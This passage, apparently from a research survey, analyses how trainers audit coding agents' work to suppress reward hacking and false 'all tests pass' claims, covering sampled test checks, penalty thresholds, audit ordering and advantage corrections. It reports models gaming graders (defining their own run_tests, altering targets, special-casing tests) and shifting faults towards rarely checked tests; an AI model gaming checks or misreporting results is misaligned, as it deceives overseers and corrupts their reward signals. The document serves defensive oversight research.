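Asking an agent directly what it did can reveal cheating it would not otherwise mention. In *Truthgate*, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not mention their special cases during the work in any of 52 cheats. When Ghosh asked for a final report on what they had changed and why, every report disclosed the special case. Neither model had been trained with a penalty for disclosing, and such a penalty might make them stop.

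Kim and colleagues, much like Transluce, search the record for a passing run whenever the final message claims that tests pass. If they find none, they log an unverified success claim, but they do not count it as reward hacking because it does not affect the score. If the record cuts off the test output, they mark the case as unclear. The search only works when the agent makes a definite claim.

Broad claims of completion are particularly unsuitable for checking with tests. In a sample of 2,157 final reports, Zeng and colleagues found that when agents called a step complete and named no shortcoming, the step still failed the hidden tests 57% of the time. The failure rate ranged from 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82% for Grok 4.7. "Complete" is a judgement about the work, and the agents may have believed it. Penalising each of these statements as a lie would confuse overconfidence with deceit.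 To check claims, the trainer should ask the agent about named tests.

### What secret, fresh samples leave open

An agent that knows which 100 of 2,000 tests are checked can break any of the other 1,900 without risk. Drawing a new 100 for every rollout and hiding the draw from the agent leaves no set of tests that is safe to break. A patch that breaks 20 tests then has a 64% chance of detection, but a patch that breaks one has only a 5% chance, which secrecy does not raise.

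Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, tested random held-out cases on real agents. They removed a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, from each of 154 hard programming problems without telling the agents. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, no program that had memorised test cases also passed the held-out ones, but some programs built on rough shortcuts did. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, wrote six shortcut programs for these problems that passed all the visible cases, and three of them also passed all the held-out cases. A typical shortcut solves small inputs properly and returns a fixed answer for large ones.

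Gabor and colleagues found that an AI judge reading the code identified clear cases of reward hacking so well that the held-out tests added little. Ten held-out cases could hardly have added more, because passing all ten rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 26%. The held-out cases also flagged four honest programs, each of which failed exactly one case. The agents had not trained against these cases, so the experiment does not show whether they would have learned to get past them.

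Training against fresh draws can also change which faults an agent produces. Suppose half of its faulty patches break 20 tests and half break one. Secret draws of 100 tests then catch about 35% of the faulty patches, and 73% of those that escape break a single test. If training shifts the agent towards the patches that escaped, and its next faulty patches follow the same proportions, the same check will catch only 21% of them. The agent has moved towards faults that small samples rarely find, without learning anything about any particular sample, since each was secret and used once. Patches that break one test are usually an improvement on patches that break 20, but one broken test can still reveal a serious fault.

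Uneven sampling leaks information in a similar way. If the checker runs half of the tests that a tracker marks as affected and 5% of the rest, the agent loses its reward for a single failure a tenth as often when the failure is among the rest. Drawing new samples keeps the agent from predicting which tests the checker will run, but over thousands of rollouts the rewards still reflect how often it runs each kind. Changing the rates from time to time makes them harder to learn, and raising the lower rate reduces what an agent can gain by learning them.

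Sampling also cannot find a fault that no test in the suite covers. *EvilGenie* drew its held-out cases from the same pool as the visible ones, whereas the held-out cases in *SpecBench* tested combinations that the visible suite left out, which helps explain why the gap there was so large. Drawing a new sample from the visible suite for each check would still have missed those failures.

Trainers therefore also need to look for exploitation directly. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited the training run every one to three days, covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 environments each time. They searched for attempts to read grader files and for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, which often meant that a constant answer was earning reward. They also rebuilt the work behind the three highest scores in each environment to see what it actually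 did. With a partial check, the trainer could submit patches with known failures, some breaking only one test, alongside the agent's own. If the checker catches the planted failures as often as the formula predicts but finds fewer failures in the agent's patches over time, either the agent has improved or its faults have shifted to tests the checker seldom checks. Rerunning all the tests on a few of the agent's patches would show which.

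## Penalties and audit budgets: turning sampled checks into a training signal

A partial rerun misses some false claims, and the agent gets rewarded for those. The trainer can still keep false claims from raising the agent's average reward by penalizing the ones it catches heavily enough. The penalty must be larger if the trainer catches a smaller share of them.

### When an honest report earns more

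Take an agent whose tests fail. If it admits this, it receives a reward h. If it claims success and the trainer believes it, it receives a larger reward a. If a check exposes the false claim, it receives c. With detection probability q, a false claim earns (1 − q)a + qc on average, so honesty earns more when

q > (a − h) / (a − c).

The numerator is what the agent gains from a false claim that nobody catches, and the denominator is how much less it gets when a check exposes the claim. The agent doesn't have to calculate this, because training reinforces whichever kind of report earns more reward.

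If the reward run covers every test in the claim and the reward depends only on the patch, a false claim gains nothing, so a = h and any penalty is enough. The two values differ when the reward run leaves out some tests, or when a model that reads the report gives credit for claimed success.

With a = 1 and h = 0, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Reward for a caught false claim (c) | Detection probability must exceed |
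|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| −1 | 50% |
| −4 | 20% |
| −9 | 10% |
| −19 | 5% |

If a caught false claim earns the same reward as an admitted failure (c = h), honesty never earns a higher reward than lying. The two earn the same even if the trainer catches every false claim. If c is as far below h as the reward for an uncaught false claim, a, is above it (c = 2h − a), the trainer has to catch more than half of the false claims for honesty to earn more on average. With a heavier penalty, the trainer can catch a smaller share.

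In a suite of 2,000 tests, a random sample of 100 has a 64% chance of catching a false claim that hides 20 failures, so a penalty of c = −1 is enough. If the claim hides five failures, the chance falls to 23%, and c has to be below about −3.4. If it hides only one, c has to be below −19.

The trainer can also raise the reward for admitting failure. With a = 1, c = 0 and h = 0.8, catching slightly more than one false claim in five is enough. But the agent then gets 80% of the full reward for reporting that it has fixed nothing, which leaves it little reason to attempt a hard bug.

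An agent is often unsure whether its tests pass. If it thinks they fail with probability u, claiming success has the higher expected reward when u × q × (a − c) is less than a − h. With q at 64% and c = −1, the agent should claim success unless it thinks the chance of failure is at least 78%. With c = −9, a 16% chance of failure is enough that it should not claim success. Heavier penalties therefore also give an agent more reason to run the tests before it reports.

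#### Why not use the largest penalty

Economists reason about fines in the same way. In *Law, Public Enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) credit Jeremy Bentham with the rule that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. Gary Becker added in 1968 that a state can save on enforcement by catching fewer offenders and raising the fine enough to keep the expected fine the same. A trainer who checks 5% of the tests and sets c below −19 is likewise using a large penalty to make up for infrequent checks.

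Polinsky and Shavell also explain why the largest fine is often a bad idea. One reason is that mistaken verdicts weaken deterrence. Acquitting the guilty lowers the expected fine for breaking the law, and convicting the innocent raises the expected fine for obeying it. Mistaken convictions also discourage people from useful activities that might get them wrongly accused.

For a claim check, the main source of mistaken convictions is flaky tests. If reruns contradict true success claims with probability φ, a truthful agent whose tests pass earns a − φ(a − c) on average. This is more than it would get for reporting failure only if

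φ < (a − h) / (a − c).

The threshold is the same as before, so it has to lie between the rate at which reruns contradict true claims and the rate at which they contradict false ones. The penalty of −19 has a threshold of 5%. If flaky tests cause a tenth of true claims to fail the check, a true claim earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1 on average, and the agent would do better to say that its working patch had failed.

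Another reason is what economists call marginal deterrence. If hiding one failure and hiding 200 carry the same penalty, an agent that is going to make a false claim has no reason to keep it small. Random sampling partly solves this by catching bigger falsehoods more often. A trainer who collects a full list of results can also penalize each false entry found by a fixed amount divided by that test's inclusion probability. The average penalty is then proportional to the number of false entries, by the reasoning behind the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

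### What the weak check's record can't reveal

The condition assumes that some check can catch a false claim. In training, a weak check that takes little compute usually scores every rollout, and a more reliable strong check, such as the full test suite, is available for some of them. Applying the strong check to a chosen rollout is called an audit. Audits would be unnecessary if the trainer could find the errors by studying the weak check's results more carefully.

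*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that this is impossible in general. The proof assumes that the weak check accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. The training record may contain every task, response and verdict, along with the model's parameters and gradients, but no other information about which responses are correct.

The proof compares two worlds with the same agent, tasks and weak check. Every accepted response is correct in the first world, while some are wrong in the second. The weak check returns the same verdicts in both, so the agent receives the same rewards and training produces the same records with the same probabilities. An alarm that relies only on those records must go off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

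Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help the trainer find them. The records could be the same whether a given accepted response is correct or wrong, so any rule for labeling it will be wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases. The trainer also can't safely discourage errors without knowing which responses are wrong. If the same records fit two cases in which the correct responses and the errors are swapped, an update that reduces errors in one case reduces correct responses in the other.

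The proof assumes that any division of the accepted responses into correct and wrong is possible, so a judge needs information that the weak check's verdicts don't contain. A judge that reads the code can still be useful because it can rule out many of these divisions. For test claims, the extra information could also come from a rerun or a protected command log.

#### A correction that leaves the reward gradient alone

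Moya and colleagues then use audits to correct the training update. From the audited errors, they compute the direction that makes those errors less likely. They remove the part that lies along the reward gradient, the direction in which training already pushes the model, and add the rest to the update. The share of accepted responses then grows as fast as it would without the correction. Since every accepted response is either correct or an error, the correction raises the share of correct responses by as much as it lowers the share of errors.

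The guarantee holds at a given moment if the audits cover all the errors the agent is making and the correction is stronger than the push towards errors. In practice, audits that cover only some of the errors can be enough if those errors resemble the rest.

The method was tested on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The weak check covered only the last two digits, and each task included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the weak check accepted 99.4% of answers on new tasks, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the trainer audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them.

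### What a penalty does inside a group

Group-relative training turns rewards into advantages, which can change how much a penalty matters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out the consequences in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* and tested them on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They call a response a hack if it passes the weak check but fails the strong one.

In another group of eight, two rollouts again earn 1 and six earn 0, so their advantages are +0.75 and −0.25. This time, an audit finds that both passes are hacks.

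- With c = 0, all eight rewards are 0 and so are all the advantages. The group no longer reinforces the hacks, but it doesn't discourage them either.
- With c = −1, the mean is −0.25. The hacks get −0.75 and the others +0.25, exactly the reverse of the advantages without an audit.

Li and colleagues call the second choice the reflected penalty. They write it as 2b − a, where b is the reward for an ordinary failure, so it is the same as the penalty that requires catching more than half of the false claims.

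In a group like this, normalisation cancels the benefit of a heavier penalty. A penalty of −9 gives the two hacks an advantage of −6.75 before normalisation, but it also makes the group's standard deviation nine times as large as a penalty of −1 would. Dividing by that deviation gives the hacks −1.73, the same as with a penalty of −1. Without the audit, they would have had +1.73. If the trainer audits the whole group with probability p, the hacks' average advantage is 1.73 × (1 − 2p), which is negative only when p is above one half.

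Without the division, as in DeepSWE's training, the deterrence condition applies unchanged. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the same group mean, so a hack is reinforced less than an honest failure exactly when its average reward is lower.

#### Which groups to audit

A hack's advantage also depends on how many other rollouts in its group pass. With 16 rollouts and normalised advantages, an uncaught hack gets +3.75 if it is the only pass, +0.97 if it is one of eight and +0.25 if it is one of 15. Each strong check can therefore reverse a larger push towards hacking in groups with few passes. These groups also need fewer checks, because auditing a group takes one strong check per pass.

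Li and colleagues therefore audit the groups with the fewest passes first:

1. Count the weak passes in each group and sort the groups from fewest to most, skipping those with none.
2. Set the budget as a fraction of all weak passes in the step.
3. Go down the list and audit every pass in each group until the next group would exceed the budget.
4. Audit that group with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of passes.
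5. Give every caught hack the reflected penalty.

For example, if four groups have one, two, three and six passes and the budget is a third of the passes, the trainer can make four checks. It audits the first two groups, which takes three checks, and audits the third with probability 1/3.

At a given point in training, this order leaves hacks with the smallest total advantage of any method that picks whole groups by their number of passes and uses one fixed penalty. The proof assumes that a check is never worth more in a group with more passes. This assumption would fail if, for example, hacks were concentrated in groups with almost all passes.

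### Two tests on models that had learned to cheat

The experiments used two training environments from earlier studies of reward hacking. In both, training started from a checkpoint where about a quarter of responses were hacks and continued for 40 more steps.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve a programming problem | Reach a target number using given numbers |
| Typical hack | Define a `run_tests` function, which the grader then runs | Change the target in the solution file |
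| Strong check | The problem's real tests | Compare the expression with the original numbers and target |
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Rollouts per step | 16 tasks × 16 | 32 tasks × 8 |
| Reward for a pass, a failure and a caught hack | 3.5, 0.5, −2.5 | 1.2, 0.2, −0.8 |
| Share of weak passes audited | 33% | 28% |

On LeetCode, three methods used the same penalty and budget rule, with three random seeds each. The results are for the last ten steps, except the number of strong checks, which is the total for the whole run.

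| What the trainer audits | Hacks | Correct responses | Strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.16% | 34–42% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Groups in random order | 36–52% | 33–43% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Single passes at random | 46–56% | 29–40% | About 2,650 on average |
| Nothing (one seed) | 53% | 37% | 0 |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps. It also needed about half as many checks as the random methods, because the budget shrinks when fewer responses pass. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of its checks caught a hack, compared with 44% to 46% when groups were audited in random order. On new problems, models from the random-order runs hacked in 49% to 62% of responses, while models from the other runs hacked in at most 0.3%. Accuracy on new problems did not differ detectably.

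In Countdown-Code, a single seed gave a similar result. Random-order auditing ended with 50.12% hacks after 2,368 checks, while auditing low-pass groups first ended with 0.08% after 1,403. Here the model trained with low-pass groups audited first also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems.

The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. In one LeetCode comparison, the trainer audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at every step. When caught hacks got the same reward as ordinary failures, the hacking rate ended at 46.37%, no better than when auditing eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, it ended at 0.04%. Auditing every pass was also unreliable without an extra penalty, with hacking rates ending at 21.09%, 1.37% and 8.36% in three seeds. Auditing every pass with the reflected penalty eliminated hacking in all three.

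Full audits without the extra penalty also left many responses that defined their own `run_tests` function but would have passed the real tests. These responses keep their reward, which reinforces the habit that produces the hacks. Training also rewards an agent for guessing correctly that "all tests pass", unless the trainer checks the command log too.

#### Smaller budgets and later starts

When audits started with low-pass groups, a budget of 10% of passes was too small to prevent hacking on LeetCode, which ended at 40.2% in one seed and 45.0% in the other. With a 20% budget, hacking ended at 0.12% and 0.27%, and the audits used less than two thirds as many checks as with the 33% budget.

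A heavier penalty of −11.5 helped only temporarily at 10%. Hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, rose to 10.2% by the end, and reached 44.9% within ten steps when training continued. Multiplying the change that an audit makes to the normalised advantages by 3.1 did work at 10%, and hacking ended at 0.04%. This avoids the cancellation described above because the multiplication comes after the division by the standard deviation.

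Auditing was also less effective when it started late. In a trial that began after 40 more unaudited steps, auditing low-pass groups first with a 20% budget still left a hack rate of 31.25%. The method depends on a large share of the hacks being in groups with few passes, and that share can shrink as hacking spreads. In the LeetCode runs without an extra penalty, the share of hacks that were in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%.

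A trainer can estimate in advance whether a set-up will work. Li and colleagues sampled responses to about 1,000 tasks from the starting model and calculated the average advantage that the audits would leave on hacks. If the average was negative, they predicted that training would suppress hacking. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 where they had recorded it beforehand. Only the sign of the average was informative, since a method that made it more negative by auditing parts of groups did worse in training.

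### Correcting for the chance of an audit

Instead of choosing a fixed penalty, the trainer can scale it to the audit rate. Inverse-propensity weighting gives a caught hack the reward

a + (c − a)/p,

where p is the chance of an audit and c is the reward that a hack should receive on average. With a = 1, c = −1 and p = 25%, a caught hack gets −7. Three quarters of hacks still get 1, and the average is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 7 = −1. The weighting works on the same principle as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. On average, the rewards match those of a full audit.

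The penalty works without normalisation. In Countdown-Code, where a caught hack received −5.94, the penalty brought hacking below 1% in all three seeds. With normalisation, hacking stayed at 19.06% in the one seed tested.

In the paper's example, a group of eight has four hacks and four ordinary failures, and an audit catches one hack. Its reward of −5.94 is so extreme that it dominates the standard deviation. After normalisation, the caught hack gets −2.42, the three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each, and the ordinary failures get only +0.17 each. A normalised advantage in a group of eight can't fall below −2.47, so a larger penalty can't make up for missed audits. Averaged over all possible audit outcomes, training on the group still slightly encourages hacking, whereas a full audit would strongly discourage it.

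#### Correcting advantages instead of rewards

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman avoid this problem in an October 2026 blog post, *Audit the group, not the patch*, by correcting the advantages after normalisation. As Li and colleagues describe the method, the trainer audits a whole group with probability p and sets each rollout's advantage to

weak advantage + (1/p) × (full-audit advantage − weak advantage).

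Groups that the trainer doesn't audit keep their weak advantages. In the group with two hacks, each hack has a weak advantage of +1.73 and a full-audit advantage of −1.73, a difference of 3.46. At p = 25%, an audit gives each hack 1.73 − 4 × 3.46 = −12.1. Each hack keeps its +1.73 the other 75% of the time, so its average advantage is −1.73, the same as in a full audit.

Sakib and colleagues studied how precisely such corrections estimate a full-suite reward on a fixed set of coding attempts, without training a model. They favour auditing groups with more passes to make the estimate more precise. Li and colleagues favour auditing groups with fewer passes because they aim to reverse the reinforcement of hacks where it is strongest.

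Li's team then trained models in Countdown-Code with both corrections and compared the results with those from low-pass-first audits and full audits. Every run used the reflected penalty as the target.

| Method | Hacks in the last ten steps | Accuracy on new problems, relative to low-pass-first | Strong checks (first seed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass groups first | About 0.1% (first seed) | – | 1,403 |
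| Inverse-propensity rewards, not normalised | Below 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower | 1,341 |
| Corrected advantages, groups drawn evenly | 0.35–2.19% | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower | 1,429 |
| Corrected advantages, low-pass groups drawn more often (one seed) | 0.27% | 1.2 points lower | 1,498 |
| Full audit | 0.12% (first seed) | From 2.2 points lower to 2.1 higher | 5,089 |

Both corrections suppressed hacking, but the models solved fewer problems. The loss must come from random variation in the updates, since the full audit has the same average update and did about as well as low-pass-first auditing. A few groups receive very large corrections and the rest receive none, so individual updates vary widely even though their average is right. Drawing low-pass groups more often recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the team used another 5,250 strong checks to set the sampling probabilities, and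 the table doesn't count those checks.

On LeetCode, correcting advantages with evenly drawn groups caused no detectable loss of accuracy, but accuracy there hardly changed even when hacking was widespread, so the comparison would probably have missed a loss. In Countdown-Code, the team also tried an adapted version of the correction by Moya and colleagues, and hacking rose to 64.80%. The original version had wrecked the model within one step, and the adapted version lacks the original's guarantees, so a result from one seed is weak evidence about the method.

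### The deterrence condition against the results

The thresholds below come from putting Li and colleagues' rewards into the simple deterrence condition, with an ordinary failure as the honest alternative. Li and colleagues don't compare their results with this condition.

| Audits and penalty | Passes audited | Condition requires more than | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, random groups, −2.5 | 33% | 50% | 36–52% |
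| LeetCode, random single passes, −2.5 | 33% | 50% | 46–56% |
| Countdown-Code, random groups, −0.8 | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| Countdown-Code, random single passes, −5.94, not normalised | 28% | 14% | Below 1% |
| The same, normalised | 28% | 14% | 19% |
| LeetCode, random groups, −11.5 | 40% | 20% | Above 31% in both seeds |
| LeetCode, random single passes, −11.5 | 40% | 20% | Below 2% in one seed, 13.7% in the other |
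| LeetCode, low-pass groups first, −2.5 | 33% | 50% | At most 0.16% |

The random audits in the first three rows fell well short of one half, so the condition predicts that they would fail. Their failure doesn't show that the method fails in general, because random audits worked when the penalty was heavy enough for the audit rate and the trainer didn't normalise.

The condition fails in the runs with a penalty of −11.5. At a 40% audit rate, twice the threshold, random group audits should have made hacking unprofitable, and by average reward they did. But these runs used normalisation, which removes most of the extra weight of a heavy penalty when the trainer audits a whole group. The 60% of groups without an audit still reinforced hacks at full strength.

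Auditing single passes did better because one reward of −11.5 raises the whole group's standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages of the uncaught hacks in that group. In the paper's calculation for a group of 16 with eight hacks and two correct solutions, the average advantage of the hacks was slightly positive with whole-group audits and clearly negative with single-pass audits. Whole-group audits did better when the penalty was 0 instead of −11.5.

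Low-pass-first auditing, by contrast, worked with fewer audits than the condition requires. The condition assumes that every hack is equally likely to be caught and equally well rewarded if it isn't. This method audits the groups in which a hack gains most with near certainty and doesn't audit the others. A trainer who uses normalised advantages should therefore treat the condition as a first estimate and also calculate the average advantage on false claims.

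### From hacked code to false reports

These experiments audit code, and no model in them gained or lost reward for a statement about test results. To apply the results to such statements, a trainer would treat a claim of success as the weak pass, an admission of failure as the ordinary failure, and a rerun of the tests as the strong check. Several conditions would also have to hold for the results to carry over.

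The first is that false claims are common enough to find. About a quarter of responses were hacks when the audits began, whereas *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of real sessions, and Anthropic's classifier flagged well under 1% of training episodes. Suppose 200 of DeepSWE's 512 rollouts in a step claim success, and one of those claims is false. Randomly auditing 28% of the claims takes 56 full reruns per step and catches the false one about once in four steps. At such low rates, false accusations could easily outnumber correct catches.

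The strong check also has to be reliable. Li and colleagues treat theirs as perfect and could use it to label every rollout for measurement. A full rerun exposes any false claim about the suite, unless the claim depends on flaky tests. If the trainer audits a group by running only 100 of 2,000 tests, the audit has a 95% chance of missing a single hidden failure. The audit rate then overstates the detection probability by a factor of 20. Inverse-propensity weighting has a related problem because the trainer knows the chance of auditing a rollout, but not the chance that a sample of tests exposes a false claim, which depends on the unknown number of failing tests.

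If the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward, a claim penalty provides a training signal only when rollouts in the same group make different claims. If all eight attempts fail and all eight reports claim success, a full audit gives every rollout the same penalty. Every advantage is then zero, and the agent doesn't learn from that group to stop making the false claim. The trainer could apply the claim penalty separately, without subtracting the group's average, or compare claims across different tasks.

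The penalty should also apply to the part of the rollout that contains the violation. A negative advantage normally applies to everything the agent wrote. That made sense in the experiments, where the hack was part of the code, but a false claim may be one sentence after an hour of useful work. Limiting the penalty to the final report would avoid discouraging that work, though none of these experiments tested it.

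Finally, a report too vague to refute has to earn less than h. Otherwise, a heavy penalty for false claims will push the agent to be vague instead of honest.

Even for code, the evidence is limited to two environments, models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and 40-step training runs that began after hacking had appeared. Li and colleagues didn't test whether hacking returns in longer training. They also warn that a strong check with blind spots would push a model towards those blind spots, as a fixed subset of tests can.
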